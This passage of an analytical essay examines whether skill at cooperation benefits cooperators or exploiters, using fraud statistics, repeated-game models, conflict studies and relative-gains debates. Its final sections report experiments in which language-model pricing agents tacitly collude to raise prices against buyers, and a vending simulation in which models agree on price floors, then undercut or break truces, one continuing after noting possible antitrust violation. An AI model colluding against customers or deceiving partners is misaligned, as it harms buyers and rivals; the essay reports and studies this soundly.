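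The figure is likely an undercount, since people who lose money to a stranger online often can't tell whether a person or a program wrote the messages. It could also overstate AI's contribution, because a human fraudster might have succeeded without AI against some of the victims whose complaints mention it. The FBI first published this category for 2025, so there is no trend yet. If all AI-related losses were new in 2025, they would account for about a fifth of the year's increase.

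beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports a much larger fraud estimate from the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, which tries to include unreported losses. In this estimate, the AI-enabled part is $6.3 billion, again about 4% of the total. This doesn't independently confirm the FBI's share, because the estimate builds on the FBI's data and both of its figures are about seven times the bureau's.

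Fraud was growing fast before capable language models became widely available. Losses reported to the FBI rose from about $1 billion in 2015 to $10.3 billion in 2022. Part of the growth may reflect more people reporting, or more of life moving online. Still, exploiters found ways to expand their operations without AI.

The investment frauds show one of those ways. They rely on long, manipulative conversations with each victim, which should be too expensive to repeat thousands of times. According to the FBI, the cryptocurrency versions cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, and organised criminals in Southeast Asia run most of them, using trafficked people as forced labour. These gangs have lowered the cost of an attempt by exploiting a second set of victims. AI could lower it further and make the method available to people without forced labour.

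These figures measure what victims lost, not what the exploiters kept after paying for staff, equipment and moving the money. The FBI also does not record how many attempts failed, so the success rate and cost per attempt in the formula remain unknown.

### Cooperators and defenders can scale too

Defenders of the positive-sum argument can reply that AI removes limits on cooperators too. Many cooperators, like the surgeon, can serve only one person at a time, but a tutor, translator or adviser who uses AI for part of the work can take on more clients. If the cooperator in the opening example serves 50 partners instead of 10 and still gains 100 from each, it makes 5,000, more than the exploiter's 4,000. A cooperator whose work can go into software could make even more, since earning 0.05 from each of a million users brings in 50,000.

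Cooperators also have advantages that grow with repetition. Partners who gain from a deal come back and recommend it to others, while victims become wary. Suppose that each time the exploiter approaches the same million people, its success rate halves. It nets 4,000 in the first year, 1,500 in the second and 250 in the third. In the fourth it would lose money, so it stops with a total of 5,750. The cooperator with only 10 partners earns 1,000 every year and passes that total in the sixth year. The comparison fails if the exploiter can find another million people who have never heard of it, which is often possible with billions of people online.

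Scaling up also demands more of a cooperator than of an exploiter, because the cooperator has to deliver something of value to every partner, while the exploiter only has to make a promise. Fraud also makes honest dealing harder to scale. People who receive many false offers start to ignore true ones, so a small honest firm that writes to strangers loses customers.

Defences can spread as cheaply as attacks. In the opening example, a filter that stops four out of every five attempts cuts the number of victims from 100 to 20. The exploiter collects 1,000, which only covers its costs, so it has no reason to continue. Without the filter, each target loses an average of 0.005, so hardly anyone would spend even a minute guarding against the attack. Together the targets lose 5,000, so a filter that protects them all is worth buying at any price below that. Someone has to organise and pay for it,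 and the gold miners had the same difficulty in protecting each other's claims. Email providers and banks can do this for their own customers.

The shared defences don't protect every target. Developers of popular software have security teams and pay outsiders to report flaws, but small programs rarely have anyone to contact. When Carlini and colleagues wrote to the developers of the vulnerable browser extensions, only one replied and fixed the problem. Attackers used to ignore such programs because they had few users. If AI makes them worth attacking, defenders will need a comparably cheap way to repair them.

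### What decides the balance

The cost of each attempt determines whether mass exploitation pays, and raising it for everyone hurts exploiters most. If every message to a stranger carried a charge of 0.005, the exploiter's cost would rise from 0.001 to 0.006 per attempt, and a million attempts would lose 1,000 instead of earning 4,000. A cooperator who wrote to 1,000 strangers to find 10 partners would pay 5 and still make nearly 1,000. The charge falls most heavily on those who fail most often, and frauds usually fail more often than honest offers. AI has the opposite effect because it makes attempts cheaper for both exploiters and cooperators.

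*Speed of detection* matters because many attacks need preparation before they earn anything. If the exploiter makes 100,000 attempts a day, it earns 400 a day. With set-up costs of 2,000, it needs five days to break even, so a defender who shuts it down after three days leaves it with a loss of 800. If AI cuts the set-up cost to 400, the exploiter breaks even after one day and has made a profit of 800 by the time the same defender shuts it down.

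Quick detection can also undo a theft. Herley notes that banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them, and that stolen passwords therefore sold for a tiny fraction of what was in the accounts. Exploiters have since found other ways to get paid. In 2025, complaints to the FBI involving cryptocurrency reported $11.4 billion in losses, more than half of all reported losses. Carlini and colleagues cite Bitcoin as an earlier technology that changed the economics of malicious software by making illicit payments easier.

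*Warnings from victims* can put a limit on exploitation that their holdings don't. Suppose each victim has a probability *q* of raising an alarm that reaches all the remaining targets and ends the fraud. On average, the exploiter finds 1/*q* victims before that happens, counting the one who raises the alarm. Each victim is worth 40 to it, the 50 it takes minus the 10 it spends on attempts. Its expected gain before set-up costs is therefore

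40/*q*

If there are enough targets, the exploiter's expected gain doesn't depend on how many there are. It depends on how often victims raise the alarm. If 1 victim in 100 does, the exploiter expects 4,000, as before. If 1 in 25 does, it expects 1,000, the same as the cooperator with 10 partners. If 1 in 10 does, it expects 400.

Authorities can pass on warnings too. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* describes an FBI operation that looks for people who are being defrauded in cryptocurrency investment schemes and warns them. Since 2024 the operation has notified more than 8,000 victims and, by the bureau's estimate, prevented over $500 million in losses, or roughly $60,000 per person. Any estimate of prevented losses is uncertain, but the amount suggests that a warning can be valuable even after the fraud has begun.

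However, the FBI observes that shame, fear and confusion often stop victims from reporting sexual extortion or asking for help. Tailored attacks could make warnings less useful even if people report just as often. One victim's description of a message can protect everyone else who receives the same one, but it may not help others recognise the fraud if an AI system writes a different message for each target.

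## When one betrayal is worth more than continued cooperation

In the first section's population model, strangers met for a single round, and defectors earned more than cooperators whatever the mix of the two. Partners who expect to meet again have a reason to cooperate, because a defector loses what it would have earned from later cooperation. But they may still defect if a single betrayal earns them more than that.

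### How much future cooperation needs

Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma, and after each round they play another with probability *δ*, the continuation probability. Each cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round. Let *R* be the reward for mutual cooperation (3 in the standard game), *T* the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator (5), and *P* the punishment for mutual defection (1).

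A player who always cooperates expects *R* from this round, *δR* from the next, *δ*²*R* from the one after, and so on. This adds up to

*R*/(1 − *δ*)

A player who defects gets *T* once and *P* in every later round:

*T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

In the standard game the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A relationship with that continuation probability lasts two rounds on average, so cooperation doesn't need a very long future. Below the threshold, no strategy can keep both players cooperating in every round, because either player can guarantee itself 1 per round by defecting and no punishment can push it lower. Above the threshold, cooperation is possible but not certain. Two players who each expect the other to defect will still defect, and a player can also extort a larger share from a partner who wants the relationship to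 continue.

| Change to the standard game | *T* | *R* | *P* | Lowest *δ* for cooperation | Average rounds at that *δ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Every payoff doubled | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| A cooperating partner is worth 1 more | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| Only the temptation raised | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0.89 | 9.5 |

The threshold depends on how the one-time gain from betrayal, *T* − *R*, compares with the loss in each later round, *R* − *P*. Doubling every payoff doubles both and leaves the threshold unchanged, so a larger surplus doesn't in itself endanger cooperation. The third row, which uses the more valuable partner from the first section, supports the positive-sum argument more strongly. That partner's skill makes cooperation easier to sustain between partners who may meet again, although it left the exploiters' lead intact among strangers.

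Cooperation becomes fragile when the payoff for betrayal grows faster than the payoff for cooperating. If the payoff for betraying a cooperative partner is 20, the partners need to expect nine or ten rounds together for cooperation to hold.

Somebody has to supply that prize. If betrayal only transfers value, the betrayer's gain of 17 over mutual cooperation is the victim's loss, and the victim falls from 3 to −14. The victim must therefore have put much more at risk than one round's earnings. (If the victim still ended up with 0, the two players could take turns betraying each other and average 10 apiece, so the betrayal would hardly deserve the name.)

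### Trust as a prize

Trusting a partner with more and more can put that much at risk. Suppose a client leaves money with an agent, who in each round either returns it and earns a fee of 2 or disappears with it. If the chance of another round is always 90%, honest service is worth 2/(1 − 0.9), or 20, to the agent. The client can safely leave 10 with this agent, but not 30.

People often entrust an agent with small sums at first and increase them as its record gets longer. Suppose the client starts with 2 and adds another 2 after every honest round, without limit. Even an agent with no scruples will stay honest until the sum reaches 38, in the nineteenth round, because before then it gains more from another fee and a 90% chance of a slightly larger sum than from taking the current one. Eighteen honest rounds therefore give the client no evidence of whether the agent is honest or waiting.

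The danger arises because the agent's fee is fixed while the sum it could steal grows. If the fee were 10% of whatever the agent holds, its future fees would be worth exactly as much as that sum, however large, and at any higher percentage it would earn more by staying honest. A client who can't afford such a fee should stop adding money once the agent holds 20.

### Stocks that a partner can seize

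Partners may also build something up together, such as savings or a shared workshop. Suppose a defector can seize its partner's share of this stock, worth *K*, on top of the usual 5. The threshold becomes

*δ* ≥ (2 + *K*)/(4 + *K*)

The minimum continuation probability needed to sustain cooperation rises from 0.50 with no stock to 0.78 with a stock of 5 and 0.89 with a stock of 15. Partners with a continuation probability of 0.8 can sustain cooperation until the stock, *K*, reaches 6.

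If the stock keeps growing, betrayal may come long before the round in which it first becomes worth more than continued cooperation. A player who can foresee that round has a reason to betray one round earlier. Its partner can work this out too and betray a round before that, and by the same reasoning cooperation may never begin. The partners can avoid this by regularly dividing the stock and taking their shares home, but then they have to give up any project that needs a large stock in one place.

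### Wages and loot

Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2004), in *Workers, Warriors and Criminals*, study a related contrast across a whole economy. One industry in their model relies mostly on labour and the other mostly on capital. People can work in either industry or live by appropriation, which here covers both crime and civil war. Appropriators take a fraction *A* of everything the industries produce, and each additional appropriator raises *A* by less than the one before.

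People move between work and appropriation until both pay the same. With *N* appropriators, a population of *L*, a wage of *w*, and *K* units of capital that each earn *r*, that happens when

*A*/*N* = *w*/(*rK* + *wL*)

The left side is the fraction that each appropriator takes, which falls as more people join in. The right side is one worker's wage as a fraction of what the economy would produce if everybody worked. When wages fall relative to income from capital, the right side shrinks, and more people turn to appropriation.

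A rise in the price of the capital-intensive good has this effect, because the industry that expands needs fewer workers than the shrinking one lets go. Solving one of the paper's examples, with 100 people and 100 units of capital, at two prices shows how strong the effect can be:

| Price of the capital-intensive good | Appropriators | Fraction taken | Total output | Income per worker | Income per unit of capital |
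|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 23 | 13% | 88 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 0.95 | 36 | 19% | 84 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

Without appropriation, the higher price would have raised the value of total output from about 102 to 103. Instead, output falls because 13 more people stop producing. The owners of capital still gain slightly, but Dal Bó and Dal Bó give another example in which they can lose too. A 5% improvement in the productivity of the capital-intensive industry raises total output, but larger improvements lower it, and a large enough one leaves both workers and owners of capital worse off.

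By contrast, better technology or higher prices in the labour-intensive industry reduce appropriation, as does a wage subsidy funded by a tax on capital. In some cases the subsidy protects so much property that even those who pay the tax are better off. Foreign aid in the form of goods, however, adds to what people can loot without raising wages, so the model predicts that it will increase conflict.

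The two forces in this model also set the threshold in the repeated game. Higher wages raise what a person gives up by turning to crime, and more valuable capital mainly raises what there is to take. But labour and capital don't correspond exactly to flows and stocks, since capital also yields an income every year, and the people in this model don't betray a long-standing partner.

### Coffee and oil in Colombia

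Dube and Vargas Duque (2013) tested the prediction with data from Colombia's civil war in *Commodity price shocks and civil conflict*. Colombian farmers pick coffee by hand, often with hired labourers, while oil production employs few people for the income it brings in. Using a database of more than 21,000 war-related events between 1988 and 2005, they examined whether violence in municipalities that produced more coffee or oil changed differently from violence elsewhere when coffee or oil prices changed.

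Such a comparison could mislead if the violence itself affected prices. Colombia exported too little oil for its violence to affect the oil price, but it was one of the largest exporters of coffee. Dube and Vargas Duque therefore used only the movements in the coffee price that they could predict from the exports of Brazil, Vietnam and Indonesia. They also used rainfall and temperature to predict where coffee would grow, in case farmers had chosen their crops in response to the fighting.

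The table shows the estimated effect of two large price changes on a municipality with average production, compared with municipalities that produced none of the commodity:

| Yearly violence | Coffee price roughly halves, 1997–2003 | Oil price roughly quadruples, 1998–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Guerrilla attacks | +18% | No clear effect |
| Paramilitary attacks | +31% | +14% |
| Clashes between armed groups | +22% | No clear effect |
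| Deaths | +14% | No clear effect |

(The article gives the price changes as 68% and 137%, but these are differences in logarithms.)

By this estimate, the fall in coffee prices led to about 1,000 additional deaths in the coffee regions over seven years. An earlier draft put the four coffee effects at only 4% to 8%, so the effect's direction is better established than its size.

Dube and Vargas Duque also examined the reasons for these changes. A 1% fall in the coffee price lowered wages by 0.56% and working hours by 0.43% in the average coffee municipality, relative to places without coffee, although the wage estimate is only weakly significant. Armed groups recruited rural workers and some paid regular wages, so lower earnings made joining them more attractive. Oil prices had no clear effect on wages or hours, but higher oil prices raised local government revenue, and paramilitaries kidnapped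 more politicians and other local leaders where revenue rose. Other commodities followed the same pattern. Violence increased when coal and gold prices rose, and decreased when the prices of sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco rose.

The oil result is the narrower of the two because it rests on 39 oil-producing municipalities and appears in only one of the four measures of violence. It is also imperfect evidence about stocks, because what armed groups seized was largely a flow. They stole royalties as they arrived each year and drilled into pipelines, though this income didn't require most local people to work. Dube and Vargas Duque add that they can't separate the effect of capital from that of a resource fixed in the ground.

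These groups had also been fighting for years, so the study doesn't show that a price change can break up a working partnership. It does support the narrower point that two changes can both make a region richer but have opposite effects on exploitation. The effect depends on whether the new wealth reaches people as pay for their work or sits where an armed group can take it.

### Betrayal that ends retaliation

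Permanent retaliation deters only if the victim can still retaliate afterwards. A partner who uses a betrayal to seize the weapons, the company or the government may never face punishment. If the betrayer earns *W* in each later round instead of *P*, the threshold for *W* below *R* is

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *W*)

With the standard payoffs, a *W* of 2 raises the continuation probability needed for cooperation from 0.5 to 0.67. At a *W* of 3, which equals the payoff from cooperation, no continuation probability below 1 is enough. Above 3, betrayal is always the better choice, and the gain from betraying now grows with the probability that the players will meet again.

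Garfinkel and Skaperdas model a case of this kind, in which two equal rivals divide a resource in each of two periods. The loser of a war disappears, so the winner doesn't have to arm in the second period. The model quantifies the point made under deterrence, that caring about the future can lead a party to fight now. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell have proposed the same explanation of war, which depends on adversaries being unable to commit to long-term limits on arms.

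Suppose two rivals contest a resource worth 100 in each of two periods, and the second period counts as much as the first. A war in the first period would destroy 10% of the resource in both periods. Leaving aside what the rivals have already spent on arms, if they settle, each gets 50 in each period but spends 22.5 on arms in the second, for a total of 77.5. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning 90 in each period, for an expected total of 90. Both therefore prefer war, even though settling is better in the first period alone, by 50 to 45.

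If the second period counted for only a tenth as much as the first, they would settle, because settling would be worth 52.75 and war 49.5. Peace also becomes more attractive as war becomes more destructive. When the future counts fully, war is no longer the better choice once it destroys 20% of the resource. It is extreme to assume that the loser is completely eliminated, but Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that in a more general model the loser need only end up much weaker than the winner.

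A party that is becoming weaker relative to its partner may strike first even if the partner has done nothing wrong. Suppose A and B are equally strong now and can share 100 a year for eleven years. Cooperation is making B stronger, and from next year B will be able to limit A to 10 a year. A fight now would destroy a fifth of each year's 100 and give A an even chance of winning the rest, for an expected total of 440. If A keeps the peace, it gets at most 200, even if B hands over the whole 100 this year. B would gladly promise A a larger share in later years, but nothing could enforce that promise once B is stronger. So a skill that raises the joint surplus can still lead to a fight if it makes one partner much stronger than the other.

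### What can keep betrayal from paying

Fear of betrayal leaves people worse off even if nobody betrays anyone. In another of Garfinkel and Skaperdas' models, two parties can work together to make something valuable, which each might seize, or work alone to make an inferior substitute, which is safe. With secure property, each would earn 1 from working together. Without it, both arm, and each ends up with 0.5 if the contest function has an *m* of 1. If working alone yields more than 0.5, they won't work together. Cooperators who can make betrayal unprofitable therefore have a lot to gain.

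Traders can make betrayal less profitable by splitting a deal into small steps. Suppose two traders each have goods that cost them 60 and are worth 100 to the other. If they swap everything at once, either can save 60 by taking the other's goods and sending nothing. A trader will be honest only if its reputation, or the prospect of another deal, is worth more than 60. If they swap a tenth at a time, a cheat saves only 6 and loses the rest of the deal. A reputation worth just over 6 is then enough to keep both honest, even at the last step, when none of the deal is left to lose.

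The traders still need that good name. If they know which step is the last and have nothing to lose afterwards, both will cheat at that step, and each then has a reason to cheat at the one before. The goods must also be divisible. Nobody can expect to sell a tenth of a secret for a tenth of the price. If every step costs each trader 0.5 in fees, a hundred steps would cost each of them 50, more than the 40 each stands to gain from the deal.

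When a deal can't be split, a deposit can reduce the temptation to betray. A player who forfeits *D* by betraying has a net temptation of *T* − *D*. In the game with a temptation of 20, a deposit of 15 brings the threshold back down to 0.5, and a deposit of 17 makes a single round safe. An escrow agent, a third party who holds the money until the goods arrive, can similarly remove the temptation for one exchange.

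But the players need enough money for the deposit, and a judge who can tell whether someone has betrayed the other. If the judge wrongly confiscates a deposit of 15 after one honest round in 20, the average cost is 0.75 per round, more than a third of the 2 that each player gains from cooperating. Players may also be tempted to trust whoever holds the deposits with too much money. A holder of 1,000 deposits could take 15,000. If it has a 99% chance of staying in business from each round to the next, it has to earn at least 150 a round for honesty to be worth as much as taking the deposits.

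If a court can enforce a contract, the parties don't need a deposit, because the court can take the penalty afterwards. As with deterrence between armed rivals, a less certain punishment has to be heavier. If the court collects half the time, deterring a one-off gain of 17 takes a penalty of 34. That penalty won't deter a betrayer who owns almost nothing besides the 20 they just took, or who can leave the court's territory. The court also has to remain stronger than the parties, so rivals fighting over control of the state can't rely on its judges to enforce their agreement.

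When the prize is power itself, the remaining option is to keep power divided, so that one betrayal can't win all of it. Suppose successful betrayers earn 4 in every later round and unsuccessful ones earn 1. If betrayal succeeds half the time, the average is 2.5 and the threshold is 0.8. If it succeeds a quarter of the time, the average is 1.75 and the threshold falls to 0.62. This works only if the remaining parties are strong enough to resist and willing to accept the losses from resisting, which is the same problem the gold miners failed to solve.

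If control is divided so that seizing the 20 takes several people, they have to share it. With two conspirators, each gets 10 and the threshold falls from 0.89 to 0.78. With four, each gets 5 and the threshold returns to 0.5. This calculation assumes that the conspirators have no particular loyalty to one another. Four members of the same family or faction may each value the whole 20 as their own, and trust one another enough to take it.

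## Zero-sum settings and cooperation against outsiders

Betrayal can lose partners the surplus they would have gone on creating together. In a zero-sum setting, two parties have no such surplus to lose, and cooperative skill cannot increase their combined gains.

Suppose one player hides a coin in either hand, the other guesses which hand holds it, and the loser pays the winner $1. If both choose at random, each averages $0. A guesser who learns to read the hider and guesses right 70% of the time wins an average of $0.40 per round, and the hider loses the same amount. The hider can stop this by tossing another coin to decide which hand to use, which brings both averages back to $0. So understanding an opponent either transfers money from one player to the other or, once the opponent counters it, has no effect.

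Communication and commitment don't help either. A hider who truthfully announces a hand loses the round, so the guesser has no reason to believe any announcement. A hider who publicly commits to one hand loses every round.

Many conflicts that look zero-sum involve some common interest. Two people dividing 100 are in a zero-sum setting only if they are certain to agree. If their talks have a 20% chance of breaking down and leaving both with nothing, together they lose 20 on average, and better bargaining could recover some of that loss.

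### When parties care about rank

Parties can also make a profitable deal nearly zero-sum by caring about who gains more. Suppose each party values its own gain minus *k* times the other's gain. A deal that gives the first party 3 and the second 2 is then worth 3 − 2*k* to the first and 2 − 3*k* to the second. The second will accept only if *k* is below 2/3. The first would accept at any *k* below 1.5, so whether they make the deal depends on the party that gains less.

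When *k* is 1, a deal's value to one party is exactly the negative of its value to the other, so no deal can make both better off by their own standards. An even split leaves both indifferent. The setting has become zero-sum even though the deal still produces 5.

Below a *k* of 1, the parties can rescue a deal by sharing the gain more evenly. The party that gains less has to receive more than *k*/(1 + *k*) of the total:

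| *k* | Value of a deal in which both gain 1 | Value of taking 1 from the other | Share that the party gaining less must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 44% |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 50% |

An agent with a *k* of 0.8 values taking 1 from its partner nine times as much as a deal in which both gain 1. It would also pay up to 0.8 to destroy 1 unit of the partner's wealth. Concern about rank therefore makes exploitation more attractive and cooperation less so, without changing what either produces.

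It also makes cooperation harder to sustain. In the standard repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the lowest continuation probability that supports cooperation becomes

(2 + 3*k*)/(4 + *k*)

To sustain cooperation, the probability that the players meet again must be at least 0.5 when *k* is 0 and 0.78 when *k* is 0.5. When *k* is 1, the minimum is 1, so players who might never meet again can't sustain cooperation.

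### Relative gains between states

Political scientists disagree about how much this matters between states. Realists hold that states must look after their own security because no authority stands above them. They argue that a state will often refuse an agreement that would benefit it if a rival would benefit more. Duncan Snidal and Robert Powell each published a model of the problem in 1991.

Snidal concluded that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states. He found that it matters much less if the states' absolute gains don't already put them in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and even less when more than two states compete. But he accepted that it may affect who cooperates with whom when a few states are much more important than the rest.

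Powell traced the concern about unequal gains to the possibility of war. The states in his model want only absolute gains, but a rival that gains more now may later use its advantage to take what they have. If war would be too damaging to be a real option, unequal gains don't create this danger, and the states can cooperate.

Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated these models in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that Snidal had used his assumptions to avoid the realist argument. He called Powell's model constructive but thought it ignored other reasons for states to be sensitive to relative gains.

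Extending the formula to more than two parties shows why their number matters. Suppose each party values its own gain minus the average gain of all the others, which corresponds to a *k* of 1. If there are only two parties, a deal in which both gain 1 is worth nothing to either. If there is a third party that gains nothing, the deal is worth 0.5 to each partner, because the average gain of the other two parties is 0.5. With ten parties, eight of which gain nothing, it is worth 0.89 to each partner.

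This improvement comes from the outsiders' losses. With three parties, the deal is worth −1 to the one left out, which cancels the partners' combined gains. If all three join and gain 1 each, the deal is again worth nothing to any of them. So in this version, having more parties makes exclusive deals attractive, but not deals that include everyone. Having more parties makes no difference if two great powers compare themselves only with each other.

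More states can also make cooperation harder. Zagare, in *Multilateral Arms Races*, models an arms race as a three-person Prisoner's Dilemma and argues that adding even one state makes the difficulties two states face much worse. Suppose a state that stops arming loses 4 units of security and gives each of the others 3. If all three stop, each gains 2. But if only two stop, they lose 1 each while the third gains 6.

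Zagare argues that all the states may still have reason to stop arming, especially if some of them can form a coalition that benefits its own members. For example, if each state that stopped made each of the others safer by 5 instead of 3, two states that stopped together would gain 1 each even if the third kept arming.

### Exclusion and collusion

With three or more parties, some can cooperate at the expense of the rest even if none cares about rank. Dafoe and colleagues discuss this as exclusion and collusion in section 5.1 of their 2020 paper. For example, cryptocurrencies, hidden websites and reputation systems can help criminals trade more safely. Interest groups work together to obtain transfers from the rest of society, and a country that becomes more united may be more dangerous to its rivals.

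Collusion is harmful because it undermines competition that benefits other people. Competition can encourage effort, reveal private information and direct resources to those who use them well, so societies forbid firms to coordinate prices, students to share exam answers, and peer reviewers to ask authors for payment. Dafoe and colleagues leave open how a social planner could encourage the right kinds of cooperation.

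An observer can't tell from the skills involved which kind of cooperation is taking place. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) defines collusion as undesired cooperation between AI agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation likewise tells students on its introductory course that there is no clear-cut technical distinction between cooperation and collusion. To tell them apart, one has to look at how outsiders are affected.

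### Pricing experiments with language models

Researchers have measured cooperation against outsiders most precisely in simulated markets. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that programs using Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method, can learn to keep prices high. When a rival cut its price, the programs lowered theirs for several periods and then gradually raised them again. But such programs need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them, so it was unclear whether firms would use them.

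Language models don't need this training, so Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put them in the same kind of market. In each of 300 periods, two agents based on GPT-4 set their prices. Each agent could see both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, but the two could not exchange messages. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion, retaliation or that the competitor was a program.

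Each firm's sales followed this formula:

*q*₁ = 100 × *e*^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / (*e*^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + *e*^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1)

The *p*s are the two prices, and the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make. The formula also implies how much buyers benefit compared with not being able to buy:

| | Competitive price | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.47 | 1.92 |
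| Units sold by both firms | 94 | 73 |
| Profit per firm | 22.3 | 33.8 |
| Buyers' benefit | 71.5 | 32.7 |
| Total for firms and buyers | 116 | 100 |

If the firms move from the competitive price to the monopoly price, they gain about 23 between them and the buyers lose about 39. The joint surplus therefore rises if we count only the two firms, but falls by about 16 if we also count the buyers.

Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two instructions. In one, they repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and in the other, they mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both, and the instruction about profitability led to total profits close to a monopolist's. The average price with the instruction about undercutting was 1.69, and it hardly changed when they added to that instruction that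 earlier profits are preferable to later ones.

The agents often wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war. To test whether this reasoning affected their prices, the researchers returned to early periods of completed runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agents then set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence than the notes alone, since a model's stated reasons may not determine its behaviour.

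Fish and colleagues got a similar result with a newer model in February 2026, when they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instruction about profitability. The average price was 1.79, and the average profit was 27.2 per firm. In a separate experiment with GPT-4, two agents bid against each other in auctions for items that they valued equally. Each earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value, at the auctioneer's expense, when their instructions emphasised that lower bids mean higher profits, compared with 0.6% when the instructions emphasised that higher bids win more often.

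#### Differences between sellers

Real competitors rarely use identical agents with the same information. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied these conditions using agents based on DeepSeek-R1, with ten runs per condition and up to 1,000 periods per run. Two patient agents settled at an average price of 1.80, 22% above the competitive price. The gap was 10% when one agent cared only about immediate profit, and 7% when only one agent could see its rival's past prices.

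Differences in ability had much less effect. A larger and a smaller model, both patient, still priced 21% above the competitive level. The larger one set a high price and the smaller one followed, although they took more than twice as long to settle as two identical agents. A gap in ability between sellers therefore doesn't necessarily protect buyers.

Keppo and colleagues report that increasing the number of sellers eventually breaks up collusion. But they compare every price with the competitive price for *two* sellers, and the competitive price falls as sellers are added. With their demand formula, the comparison changes considerably:

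| Patient sellers | Price reached | Above the two-seller competitive price | Competitive price for this many sellers | Above that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers reached exactly the price that a monopolist owning all three firms would choose. Five sellers never settled on a common price, so their figure is an average of the lowest prices in the final period. Buyers still paid more than the competitive price with five sellers, but prices may have stayed high because the sellers had not finished learning, not because they were cooperating.

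#### Differences in how firms use the model

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market, where the firm with the lowest price makes all the sales. Most standard learning algorithms end up charging close to cost in such a market. Language models that chose a price every period and saw a detailed record of rivals' recent prices kept prices high when competing with each other. Models that received only summaries, and set probabilities over a range of prices every 25 or 50 periods, moved their prices towards cost. Further tests in a less harsh market suggested that the information the models received mattered more than the form of their answers.

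A language model can also lead a simple competitor to raise prices. One competitor raised its price one step whenever it made a sale and lowered it one step whenever it didn't. From the third period, the language model charged the same price as the competitor, so both made sales and the competitor kept raising its price. By period 21, both were charging the highest price allowed.

Models that chose a new price range every 25 periods earned 71% to 72% of the industry's profit over 2,000 periods against four standard learning algorithms, mostly by undercutting them. The models gained at their competitors' expense, but buyers got lower prices. Buyers can benefit when sellers use their skill to compete with each other and lose when sellers use it to cooperate.

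A faster-learning algorithm kept its price one or two steps below a language model's high price and earned 71% of the profit over 300 periods. Bichler and colleagues therefore don't claim that language models beat every competitor or that their advantage lasts indefinitely.

These experiments leave out much of what limits real cartels, including new firms entering the market and buyers who organise. They show what the agents can do, but not how often firms' agents do it. Keppo and colleagues cite some evidence from real markets. Assad and colleagues (2024) found that algorithmic pricing raised profit margins only where all local competitors had adopted it.

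### One agent in both roles

An agent can cooperate with its rivals against its customers and then exploit the rivals too. In a simulation by Andon Labs, several AI models ran competing vending machines. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes how GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors not to sell drinks for less than $2.15. The drinks cost $1.50 each. Once they had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

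The reward for such a betrayal can be large. If three sellers share 300 customers equally at $2.15, each makes a profit of $65. If one charges $2.14 and all the customers buy from it, its profit rises to $192. Customers save only a cent each unless the betrayal starts a price war.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements and broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. At one point it identified price-fixing as a possible violation of American competition law, but it later moved towards similar arrangements. Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs. Sol paid $655 and still won, so treating customers worse was not necessary for success. Six runs provide little evidence about the models in general.

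The positive-sum argument compares what a skill earns for cooperators with what it earns for exploiters. A seller in a cartel is both. In the market that Fish and colleagues used, each seller gains about 11.5 by moving to the monopoly price. The seller earns this money by cooperating with its rival, but the money comes from buyers. Counting it only as a gain from cooperation would make the argument appear to succeed in a case where the skill had made people poorer overall.

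Although buyers agree to every purchase, human cartels usually deceive them by pretending to compete. Programs that merely learn not to undercut each other may not deceive anybody, so they don't clearly meet the definition of an exploiter used here, but buyers lose just as much. To know whether cooperation creates value, we have to count everyone it affects, including those who had no say in the agreement.

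### Does broad membership solve the problem?

Defenders of the argument can reply that Dafoe and colleagues' hypothesis covers only widely shared gains in skill. If nearly everyone joins the cooperating group, few outsiders are left for it to exploit.

A small model shows when the members would want this. Suppose a coalition in a population of 100 takes 1 from each outsider and shares the proceeds equally. Each member also gains 0.03 from cooperating with each fellow member:

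| Members | Gain from outsiders, per member | Gain from fellow members, per member | Total per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.00 | 0.27 | 9.27 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.47 | 2.47 |
| 100 | 0 | 2.97 | 2.97 |

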